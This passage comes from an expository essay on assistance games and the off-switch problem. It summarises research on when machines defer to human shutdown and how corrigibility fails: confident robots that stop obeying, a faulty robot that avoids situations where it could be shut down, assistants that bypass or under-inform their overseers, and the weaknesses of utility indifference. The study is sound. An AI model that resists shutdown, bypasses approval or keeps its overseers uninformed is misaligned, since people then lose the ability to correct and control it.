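Teaching mattered more clearly in the 2016 paper's experiment, which simulated a robot navigating a grid. For the first half of the game, a simulated human steered the robot while it tried to infer which areas she valued. The robot then started again from a random place and acted alone. When the human only tried to collect as much reward as she could, she went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other areas. When she chose a route to teach the robot, she also visited other valuable areas.

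Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried both approaches with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. Teaching did better on all their measures, including how much reward the robot missed because it had inferred the wrong preferences. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be fairly good, but not perfect, at getting what she wanted. However, the human was simulated and knew exactly how the robot learned.

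Passive watching can also leave a person unable to correct a robot, as Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show with a block-building game. The human wants one of two shapes. The first shape needs the next block to go at the side, while the second allows it to go at the side or on top. If she wants the first shape, she puts the block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone thinks this move is certain if she wants the first shape and has a probability of one half if she wants the second. If b is the probability it gave the first shape beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

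P(first shape | block at the side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.3, the new probability is only about 0.46, so the robot still builds the second shape. Putting the block on top would be worse, since that would rule out the first shape. Whenever b is below one third, the human can't use a block to get the robot to build what she wants.

A robot reasons differently if it expects her to teach it. She could have made it obvious that she wanted the second shape by putting the block on top, so when she puts it at the side, the robot concludes that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution in games where one action is enough to reveal the goal. The game doesn't let her say "no", as a real person could. But a real person could face the same problem with any machine that treated what she said as weak evidence and was already confident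 enough that it knew better.

Teaching can fail if the human and the robot interpret the lesson differently. Suppose a human values each paperclip at 0.9 and each staple at 0.1 (θ = 0.9), but makes two staples because she expects the robot to make the paperclips. If the robot infers that she prefers staples, it makes 90 more of them, worth 9 to her, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that strategies based purely on communication can be optimal, but can do arbitrarily badly if the human and the robot use different codes.

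### What Russell claims for these machines

Russell says that a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people, under certain assumptions about the robot's prior. He credits this result to the 2016 paper, although none of the three theorems in its main text states it. The basic reasoning is that if the robot has the option of doing nothing, and doing nothing leaves people no worse off than having no robot, then its best plan must be at least as good for them in expectation as having no robot.

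But the robot calculates that expectation from its prior, which is assumed to give some probability to what people really want and not to be systematically biased. Suppose the office robot is certain that θ is at least 0.6, when it is actually 0.1. It will make 90 paperclips whatever the human does, and they will be worth only 9 to her. If storing them costs her more than that, she would be better off without the robot.

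More evidence won't necessarily solve this problem. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell shows that if a robot's model of preferences leaves out something a person cares about, the robot can go on making mistakes indefinitely. Designers of machines that learn preferences therefore still have to think about what matters to people, though including many possibilities is easier than picking the right one.

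Russell also claims that such a robot will generally be "minimally invasive", because it will avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. If a person asks for coffee, the robot can infer that she probably values coffee more than it had thought, but it learns nothing about whether she would like her furniture moved. That uncertainty doesn't matter as long as the robot leaves the furniture alone. Russell adds that the world already reflects people's preferences to some extent, because people have long been acting on them. If a stack of papers has stayed on a desk for months, its owner probably wants it there, or at least doesn't mind it.

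This is a sensible starting point for a household robot, but it depends on people having been able to change things they disliked. Cancer, for example, exists even though people don't want it. Leaving everything else alone is also harder for a machine that runs an economy, because almost anything it does will change something people care about.

According to Russell, even a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will take "empowering" actions, which give that person more options. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses a related idea to train assistants without inferring what people want. A coding assistant trained this way fills in the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. It avoids some mistakes about her goals, but it can't help much with decisions that depend on them.

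### From toy games to Minecraft

Solving an assistance game is difficult because the players have different information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made it easier by proving that any such game can be turned into a Markov decision process with a single decision-maker and a partly hidden state. We can imagine this decision-maker as a coordinator who doesn't know θ, but tells the human what to do for every possible θ and the robot how to respond. The problem has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and the robot doesn't have to remember the whole history because its current beliefs about θ are enough.

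This takes far less computation than general methods for two players who know different things, but there can still be far too many instructions to compare. If the human has 3 actions and 10 possible preferences, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to instruct her at each step. With 20 possible preferences, there are about 3.5 billion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has all the relevant information. It also relaxed the assumption that she is rational. But researchers still used very small games, usually with about ten possible preferences or fewer.

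In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much bigger assistance game. In their version of Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct change to a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it did better by not building. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

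Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. Training the assistant required a realistic simulated person, so the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and combined a model that imitated them with one that planned ahead.

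They compared the result with assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a chatbot. One learned to predict what a builder would do next (pretraining), and another then learned to imitate an expert human assistant (supervised fine-tuning). Each worked with the simulated person on 1,000 houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant |
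|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than without an assistant. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

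These results show that assistance games can work even when there are far too many possible goals to list. They are weaker evidence that the method is better than the usual way of training chatbots, since the fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions with an expert to imitate, and chatbot developers have far more data. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later stage in which people compare a model's answers, because they thought people would find it hard to judge single actions, such as a step to the left. A house plan is also much simpler than most preferences, because it is complete, it stays the same, and a computer can count every mistake.

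### A guarantee of 63 percent

AssistanceZero has no proof that it will find a good solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round, the human has a preference that the assistant can't see. She acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They have no agreed language, so they must learn what her actions mean as they play.

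Even a small version of this game, with 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, has about 30 billion possible pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response to each human action. The human picks the item that best fits her preferences. A new item adds less as the menu grows, and problems with this kind of diminishing return have good approximate solutions.

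They measure success by "assistance regret", which compares what the players earn with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

Regret = α × (best possible total) − (actual total)

With their algorithms, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. After T rounds, the average is roughly proportional to 1/T^¼, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds, or only about four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every such game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

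A guarantee of 63 percent would be little comfort if the machine were very powerful. If perfect play would earn a reward of 1 every round, the assistant could earn nothing in more than a third of rounds and still meet the guarantee. However, this is a worst-case limit, and many real problems may be easier. The proof assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round and that its behaviour doesn't affect what the human will want later.

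### How far this is from today's leading models

Developers train today's chatbots with methods other than assistance games. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the usual methods, in which a model may learn from selected conversations, a reward model based on human feedback, and a written specification of how it should behave. These methods can teach a model a great deal about what people want, but they don't require it to keep track of several possible goals and act on that uncertainty. Laidlaw and colleagues add that training a model to produce highly rated single answers discourages it from asking questions and may reward it for fooling its raters.

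They suggest how developers could use an assistance game instead. One language model would play a person with a task hidden from the assistant, the assistant would chat with it, and another model, which was given the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have an incentive to ask about the task, and less incentive to fool the simulated person, because the judge would score it on the actual task. But the assistant would be trained to maximize the judge's score, so it could learn to exploit any systematic mistakes the judge made.

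So far, researchers have found it easier to add this kind of reasoning to a finished model. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, note that earlier methods for solving assistance games can't handle goals and conversations in ordinary language. In their system, REVOIR, a language model lists several things the user might mean and estimates how likely each is. The system then predicts how the user would answer a question and, like the household robot in the curry example, asks only if the answer would probably improve the result enough to justify the interruption.

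On a test of planning household tasks for simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of their preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often acted without asking. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and generally asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

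*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports more encouraging results for ordinary models. In a task of placing pieces according to instructions, all three models it examined asked more questions when they were less certain which piece the person meant, though GPT-5 asked far more than the others. Both findings could be true, since a model that reasons longer may become more certain of its interpretation, whether or not it is right.

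REVOIR makes an assistant better at finding out what a user wants, but it doesn't change the objectives the underlying model acquired in training. If that model had learned to pursue a different goal, it could use the same questions to learn how to achieve it. Russell's first principle requires that the machine's only objective be to satisfy human preferences, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that for a large language model.

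## The off switch: when a machine has reason to accept it

A household robot that is unsure whether its owner likes curry asks before cooking, because the answer might change its plan. The same logic can give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone, which the coffee robot didn't have. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed this with a very small assistance game.

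A robot has an action in mind and moves first, choosing among three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Waiting is a form of deference, which means letting a person decide even though the machine could act on its own.

Let U be the value of the action to the human, and let being off be worth 0. She knows U, while the robot only has beliefs about it, but the robot's objective is to get her the best outcome it can. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot can therefore expect:

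Act: E[U]
Switch off: 0
Wait: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. This is the main theorem of the off-switch game, and it closely resembles the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

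Suppose a garden robot is considering cutting down an old pear tree. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner wanting more light, in which case cutting down the tree is worth +10 to her, and 0.3 to her loving the tree, in which case cutting it down is worth −20.

Fell the tree: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
Switch off: 0
Wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better than felling by 6, which is the expected loss the owner can prevent. The robot would fell the tree if it couldn't consult her, so timidity alone doesn't explain why it waits. It also has no reason to switch itself off.

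The result depends on the owner having a reason for what she does. If lightning disabled the robot half the time, regardless of the tree's worth, waiting through the storm would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to act first. The robot should protect itself against lightning but not against its owner, because only her decision is evidence about U. A machine with a fixed objective lacks this reason to distinguish between them, so it protects itself against both.

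### When the person makes mistakes

The owner might misunderstand the plan or press the wrong button. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth less:

Wait: 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1, the value of felling the tree, as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the robot would defer even to someone who is wrong 45% of the time.

Now suppose the robot has watched the owner for a year and is 99 percent sure that she wants the light:

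Fell the tree: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7
Wait: 0.99 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.01 × 20 × e = 9.9 − 10.1e

Waiting is now better only if the owner errs less than about 2 percent of the time. She and the switch are as reliable as before, but the robot has become sure enough to ignore anyone who makes one mistake in twenty. If it were completely certain, it would defer only to someone who never made mistakes.

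In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extend the calculation to any beliefs and let the human be worse at one kind of decision than the other. If the owner wrongly stops a good action with probability x and wrongly allows a bad one with probability y, waiting is worth 7(1 − x) − 6y to the original garden robot. An owner who approves everything has x = 0 and y = 1, so waiting is worth 1, the same as acting. A robot therefore gains nothing by consulting someone who always approves, and it will stop asking if asking has any drawback.

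Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the human allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, the owner allows the felling 73 percent of the time when it is worth 10 to her, but only 12 percent of the time when it is worth −20. Waiting is then worth about 4.4. The assumption seems reasonable for pear trees, but it may be too optimistic for a very capable machine, because the plans with the largest consequences may also be the hardest for people to understand.

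Deferring to an unreliable person can also be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and has little uncertainty about what it should do. They say it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, and most people would agree. But the same calculation applies to an adult supervising a machine so capable that, by comparison, her decisions are about as good as a toddler's.

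Designers can't solve this by making the robot less sure than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who exaggerates a robot's uncertainty about its customer. This gave the robot more reason to wait, but beyond a certain point it also made the robot less valuable to the customer, because the robot was worse at picking actions to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot was most valuable when it was as uncertain as its evidence justified.

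### A machine that has learned enough to disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) turn the toddler example into a general argument. A self-driving car should give up control when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child accidentally turns on manual driving. In their model, a robot uses a person's series of orders to estimate what she wants. It may then disobey an order if it estimates that she would prefer a different action.

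A robot that always obeys can do no better than the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person giving orders does at least as well on average, and does better over time if she sometimes makes mistakes. As the robot learns her preferences, it obeys less. If she gives the best order 80 percent of the time, the share of orders it obeys also approaches 80 percent, because it eventually follows an order only when it would have chosen the same action without one.

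The machine deferred to the person because it had something to learn from her. Once it has learned everything her behaviour can teach it, her attempt to switch it off gives it no new information. Critics of Russell's approach call this the problem of fully updated deference, a name from an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. If the garden robot becomes 99.9 percent sure that the owner wants the light, it will ignore her unless she makes mistakes less than 0.2 percent of the time.

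An owner has reason to want an off switch even for a machine that really has learned what people want. Without one, she would be like the tenant with the agreeable landlord, comfortable but without any power. And if the machine had become confident of something false, she would need the switch most when the machine had least reason to respect it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a better answer, which is that the owner may know something about the world that the robot doesn't. She might have heard, for example, that the pear tree is holding up the garden wall. A robot that allows for this has a reason to defer to her even when it knows exactly what she wants. But this reason also gets weaker as machines come to know more about the world than people do.

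A machine may also be able to learn what its owner wants without asking her. Suppose the garden robot could disable its switch, read the owner's old letters, learn for certain whether she loves the tree, and then decide. That would be worth 7 to it, while asking her is worth 7 − 13e, so it would rather read the letters than ask an owner who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. A more capable machine would probably have more such sources.

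Milli and colleagues think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience, because their models of people will be wrong. One way to do this is for a robot to start with whichever preferences best explain the person's orders, ignoring its prior beliefs about what people want. Such a robot follows a person's first order at least as readily as any other robot that infers preferences from orders. They also suggest letting robots consider too many things that people might care about rather than too few. In simulations, robots that were missing something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had simply obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant things obeyed more than necessary at first, but still learned to do better than if they had simply obeyed.

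They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how well its model can explain each one. Unless the model can explain nearly all of them, the robot concludes that the model is missing something and continues to obey. In simulations, robots whose models were missing features did better with this test, and robots with good models did as well as before.

### The price of asking

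The garden robot example assumed that interrupting the owner had no downside, but people's time is valuable. If each interruption loses c in value, the robot that was 70 percent sure will ask as long as c is below 6. The robot that was 99 percent sure will ask only if c is below 0.2, even if the owner never makes mistakes. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines the theorem's assumptions that asking has no downside, that the human is rational, and that the players meet only once. Freedman and Gleave find that minor changes to these assumptions can produce a machine that avoids correction.

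They add that a machine which defers imperfectly may still protect people from the worst outcomes. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose the garden robot is 99 percent sure that an action is worth +10, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is worth −10,000. Acting without permission is worth about −90 on average, so the robot will never do it. It will ask if the loss from asking is less than 9.9, and otherwise it will switch itself off. It will also prefer switching off to asking if its owner makes mistakes more than about 9 percent of the time. Such a machine becomes more cautious as the possible disaster gets worse, provided that it recognises the disaster as possible.

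Failing to ask is also less serious than disabling a switch, though the original game treats them as the same move. A robot that decides a question isn't worth its owner's time might still leave its switch intact, and she could stop it if she looked out of the window in time. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a variant in which disabling the switch carries a separate penalty.

### When the machine's model is wrong

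The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human are correct, but people want an off switch mainly in case something has gone wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrates the effect of a single programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows which value θ has, but the robot thinks the two are equally likely.

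In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. This robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. As a result, the human loses 50 in 5 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than she can gain in all the other games together.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because no answer about θ would change the faulty robot's mind. It is uncertain, as Russell recommends, but not about the thing that is wrong. Carey then tries some repairs:

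- Engineers can force the robot to shut down when told to. The human can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else, which is worth 0.9 per game on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which she could give the command, it will.
- Engineers can give the robot a large reward for shutting down. Then the robots that work properly also shut down, and nobody gets anything done.

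Carey also finds a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. Whenever the human chooses the good one, the robot scores its prediction as perfect. It passes its own test, stops obeying, and takes the bad action from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later command to do so.

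One reply in the online discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* is that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some methods are more fragile than others. That is fair, but an off switch is supposed to be the last resort. If it works only when the robot's prior, reward function and way of classifying actions are all correct, it will fail in many of the cases where people need it. Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, in a robot with some slight reason to keep it. He thinks this is feasible within assistance games but doesn't build such a module.

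### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

A robot may bypass the human it works for if each knows something the other doesn't, even if the robot has a perfect model and the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game about deleting files.

A human wants an AI assistant to delete some files from her computer, which runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. She knows which, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. It can see which, but she can't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

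| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. The worst result, −5, is a crash.

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. If the human has version 1.0, running unknown code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. Their average payoff over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

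They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees if she has version 2.0:

Legacy code, run at once: 3 − 1 = 2
Modern code, after asking: 0 + 5 = 5
Average over four combinations: (2 + 5)/4 = 7/4

Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the pair can do. The assistant bypasses a rational human half the time in order to help her. Running legacy code is fairly safe on either version, and if the assistant asks only about modern code, she can infer from its request which code it has.

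It seems natural to fix this by giving the human more information, but that can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the game, there are three equally likely operating systems and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the human knows only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. The best policy is for the assistant always to wait and for her to agree only if she has version 2.0. This policy is worth 1 on average. If the assistant ran code A without asking, the average would fall to 5/6.

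Now suppose she can see the full version number. If the assistant still always waits, she will also agree when she has version 1.1, and the average rises to 7/6. But if it runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, she knows that any request concerns code B. She can then refuse on version 1.0, where code B would crash, and agree on the other two versions. This raises the average to 4/3, so the assistant now bypasses her whenever it has code A. Her new knowledge is most useful if she can also infer the type of code from the request, which is possible only if the assistant doesn't ask every time.

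Garber and colleagues also find, surprisingly, that giving the assistant less information can make it defer less. They find that knowing more can even leave the human worse off if she doesn't account for how the assistant decides when to ask, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

In this model, an assistant that can honestly tell the human everything it has observed can always defer without any loss. In the first game, it would tell her which code it had. She would run the code only when the two matched, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, better than 7/4. But limited communication doesn't always help. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. A superhuman machine might know far more than it could explain to anyone, which would put it in a similar position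 to an assistant with too few messages.

Garber and colleagues argue that something may still have gone wrong in these games, even though the assistant always does what is best for the human on average, because the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. For example, she may want to be the one who decides what happens on her computer.

Sometimes, however, the failure to ask does serious harm. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. The robot's sensors show that it is broken. The operator can't see this and thinks there is only a 30 percent chance of a hazard:

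0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

She would approve the plan if the robot asked, and asking costs 100. The robot foresees this, so it doesn't ask, and the stack very likely falls into the aisle.

If she and the robot had agreed that it would ask only when it had found a hazard, the request itself would be a warning, and she would stop it. Tong's robot can't explain what is wrong or cancel its own plan, though a real one probably could. But the example shows that an approval process can fail even if the machine's goal is to help and the person reasons correctly from what she knows. If a machine asks about everything, people can't tell from a request that anything is wrong.

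### Making a machine indifferent to its switch

Other researchers have tried to make machines accept shutdown without relying on their uncertainty about what people want. Much of this work starts from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues. A corrigible system is one that accepts correction and shutdown and doesn't work against them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates the paper's five conditions:

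- The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't try to stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't try to bring about its own shutdown.
- Any other agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The oldest of these designs is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues developed. If someone shuts the machine down, it gets a reward equal to what it would have expected to receive by carrying on. The coffee robot would score 1 whether it delivered the coffee or was switched off. Disabling its switch would lower its score by 0.01, so it would leave the switch alone.

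Carey shows that a tiny incentive can upset this balance. If the robot could use the parts of its switch for something worth 0.01, it would score 1.01 by taking the switch apart. Carey and Everitt add that an indifferent machine has no reason to maintain a switch used only for shutdown, to keep people well informed, or to avoid building helpers that ignore commands. A later version, causal indifference, makes the machine plan for being told either to stop or to continue, while ignoring its own influence on which will happen. This gives it a reason to build obedient helpers, but still no reason to keep people informed.

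Carey and Everitt propose their own algorithm, which lets the machine pursue any goal as long as it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. This works by definition, but checking for caution and vigilance requires knowing what the person values. They admit that anyone who could write those values down could simply build a machine to maximise them.

The five conditions may not be enough either. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that satisfy all five and a sixth, but it also describes an agent that satisfies them all and is still less corrigible than its designers would want. Wängberg and colleagues mention two simpler ideas, preventing a machine from ever learning that people can shut it down, or making it want to be off. But a machine that can read would probably find out that it can be shut down, and a machine that wants to be off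 has a reason to provoke people into switching it off.

### A machine with no preference about how long it runs

A 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley helps explain why the problem is so hard. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the theorem assumes that an agent's preferences are consistent in several ways, such as being transitive and not depending on what other options are available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether anyone has tampered with the button. Thornley proves that such an agent will follow its preferences about those results even when it can influence the button. Many agents would expect to achieve more by staying on, and many would therefore try to prevent shutdown.

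Thornley's own design gives up one kind of consistency. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Suppose a coffee robot might run for one hour or ten. It prefers making six cups in one hour to five, and sixty cups in ten hours to fifty. But it has no preference between five cups in one hour and fifty in ten.

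Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the robot were indifferent between five cups in one hour and fifty in ten, it would prefer fifty-one in ten hours to five in one, so the extra cup would give it a reason to disable its switch. The parts of the switch undermine utility indifference in this way. Thornley's robot also has no preference between five cups in one hour and fifty-one in ten, so a small bonus gives it no reason to disable the switch. It tries to do well in however much time it gets, and it won't give up any coffee to get more time.

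The design doesn't require the machine to know or care what people want, so an error about human values need not affect the switch. But it depends on training that produces these unusual preferences and on the machine keeping them. It also protects people only if they notice a problem and press the switch, and a machine that doesn't resist shutdown can still do harm before they do.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that these approaches belong together. It treats shutdown as a special kind of assistance game, in which every action comes with an instruction about whether to shut down. The machine's preferences about shutdown and its preferences about its task must be independent of each other. Non-Archimedean utilities have different ranks, and no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for the loss of a higher-ranked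 one.

### Putting deference first

Nayebi's design also uses ranks. He proves that no single reward function of the usual kind can meet all five conditions in every environment where a machine can shut down, tamper with its own rewards, or cause disasters that its reward function scores as good. His machine therefore has five separate objectives, in order of importance: wait for permission, keep its switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task.

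The task comes last, and its value is bounded, so the other objectives can always outweigh it. Suppose the task can be worth anything from −20 to +20 and has a weight of 1, while irreversible effects have a weight of 41, truthfulness 42, and waiting 83. A machine that acts without waiting scores −83 on that objective instead of +83, a loss of 166. It could gain at most 165 in return (84 from truthfulness, 41 from irreversible effects and 40 from its task), so it always waits.

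It does this no matter how confident it is or how many mistakes the human makes. It would wait for the pear tree's owner even if she chose at random. It would also wait in both file-deletion games, because knowing more or less doesn't change the weights. Nayebi also allows for imperfect training. If the machine learns its objectives with small errors, the probability that it breaks a rule in a single round is at most proportional to those errors.

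The design assumes that someone can define waiting, switches and truth in a way that a very capable machine can't misread. Constant waiting also means that a person must approve everything the machine does, which removes much of the reason for having a machine that can act by itself. Nayebi proves that a corrigible machine can still be harmful on average, and that a machine can be beneficial without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, he has to add two of Carey and Everitt's conditions, vigilance and caution.

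### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, try to avoid the need for constant human approval. They leave a trained AI system unchanged and add a layer that decides, at each step, whether the system acts or asks. At the same moment, the human decides whether to trust the system or oversee it. She can correct an action or shut the system down only if it asks and she has chosen to oversee.

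The main theorem says that if the system benefits by acting instead of asking, its choice doesn't leave the human worse off. This holds if the incentives of both the system and the human follow a shared measure, called a potential, and if the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the system and the human the same reward, but then the theorem becomes almost trivial, because anything that benefits the system also benefits the human.

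Overman and Bayati also consider rewards that are only partly shared. Suppose each player's reward has a private part of up to 0.1 per step, and the discount rate is 0.99. The guarantee then only limits the human's loss to 4 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 40. The penalty for an unsafe action in their simulation was 50, so even small differences between the players' rewards can make the guarantee very weak.

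In that simulation, the researchers trained a robot to cross a grid and then put lava in its path. The robot and a simulated human shared a penalty for entering the lava and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so she corrected the robot by picking a safe move at random. At first, about 15 percent of actions were unsafe. After further training, none were, and the two players asked or oversaw about 28 percent of the time. The researchers also tested the method on 144 tasks in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and payment services, and they report fewer safety violations. A language model played the human in those tests, so they don't show how real people would behave.

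This design assumes that someone can say in advance which actions are unsafe and that the human can recognise them. It also gives her no way to intervene when the system chooses to act. Overman and Bayati deliberately left that out to study what makes a system ask when nobody can force it to. In the lava simulation, the system asked because training had penalised it for every unsafe step, but people can't train a machine this way against a disaster that must never happen even once.

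## Human preferences as the measure of benefit

In the off-switch game, a single number, U, stood for how good the robot's action was for its owner. A machine meant to be beneficial in the real world needs something to replace that number, and Russell proposes human preferences, which he defines as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is a set of possible futures, each with a probability. Someone choosing between a safe job and a risky one is choosing between two lotteries, and each future in them includes everything that follows, for her family and her country as well as her career.

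Critics often ask Russell whose values he plans to put into the machine. He replied in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knows in the field believes in "a single universal set of human 'values'" to install. Any list of values would be another incomplete fixed objective. People's values also differ, but a machine that learns from each person doesn't need everyone to agree. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* therefore proposes technologies that respond to human values and needs "whatever they are".

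In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell contrasts this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which tells robots to protect their own existence. He thinks that law is unnecessary because, if people want a robot to last, their preferences already give it a reason to protect itself. But Russell's machine isn't neutral either, because its designers have chosen one value for it, that of satisfying people's preferences.

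### What a losing move shows

A person who loses a chess game made a mistake somewhere. Russell points out that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might instead infer that the loser wanted to lose. To avoid this error, the machine needs to know how people make mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't supply this knowledge. They describe a person as having a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Together these produce her policy π, which is what she does in every situation:

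p(R) = π

Suppose a machine already knows π perfectly, so it can predict every move a chess player will ever make. Several explanations still fit:

- She wants to win, and she plays quite well but makes mistakes.
- She wants to lose, and she is terrible at losing.
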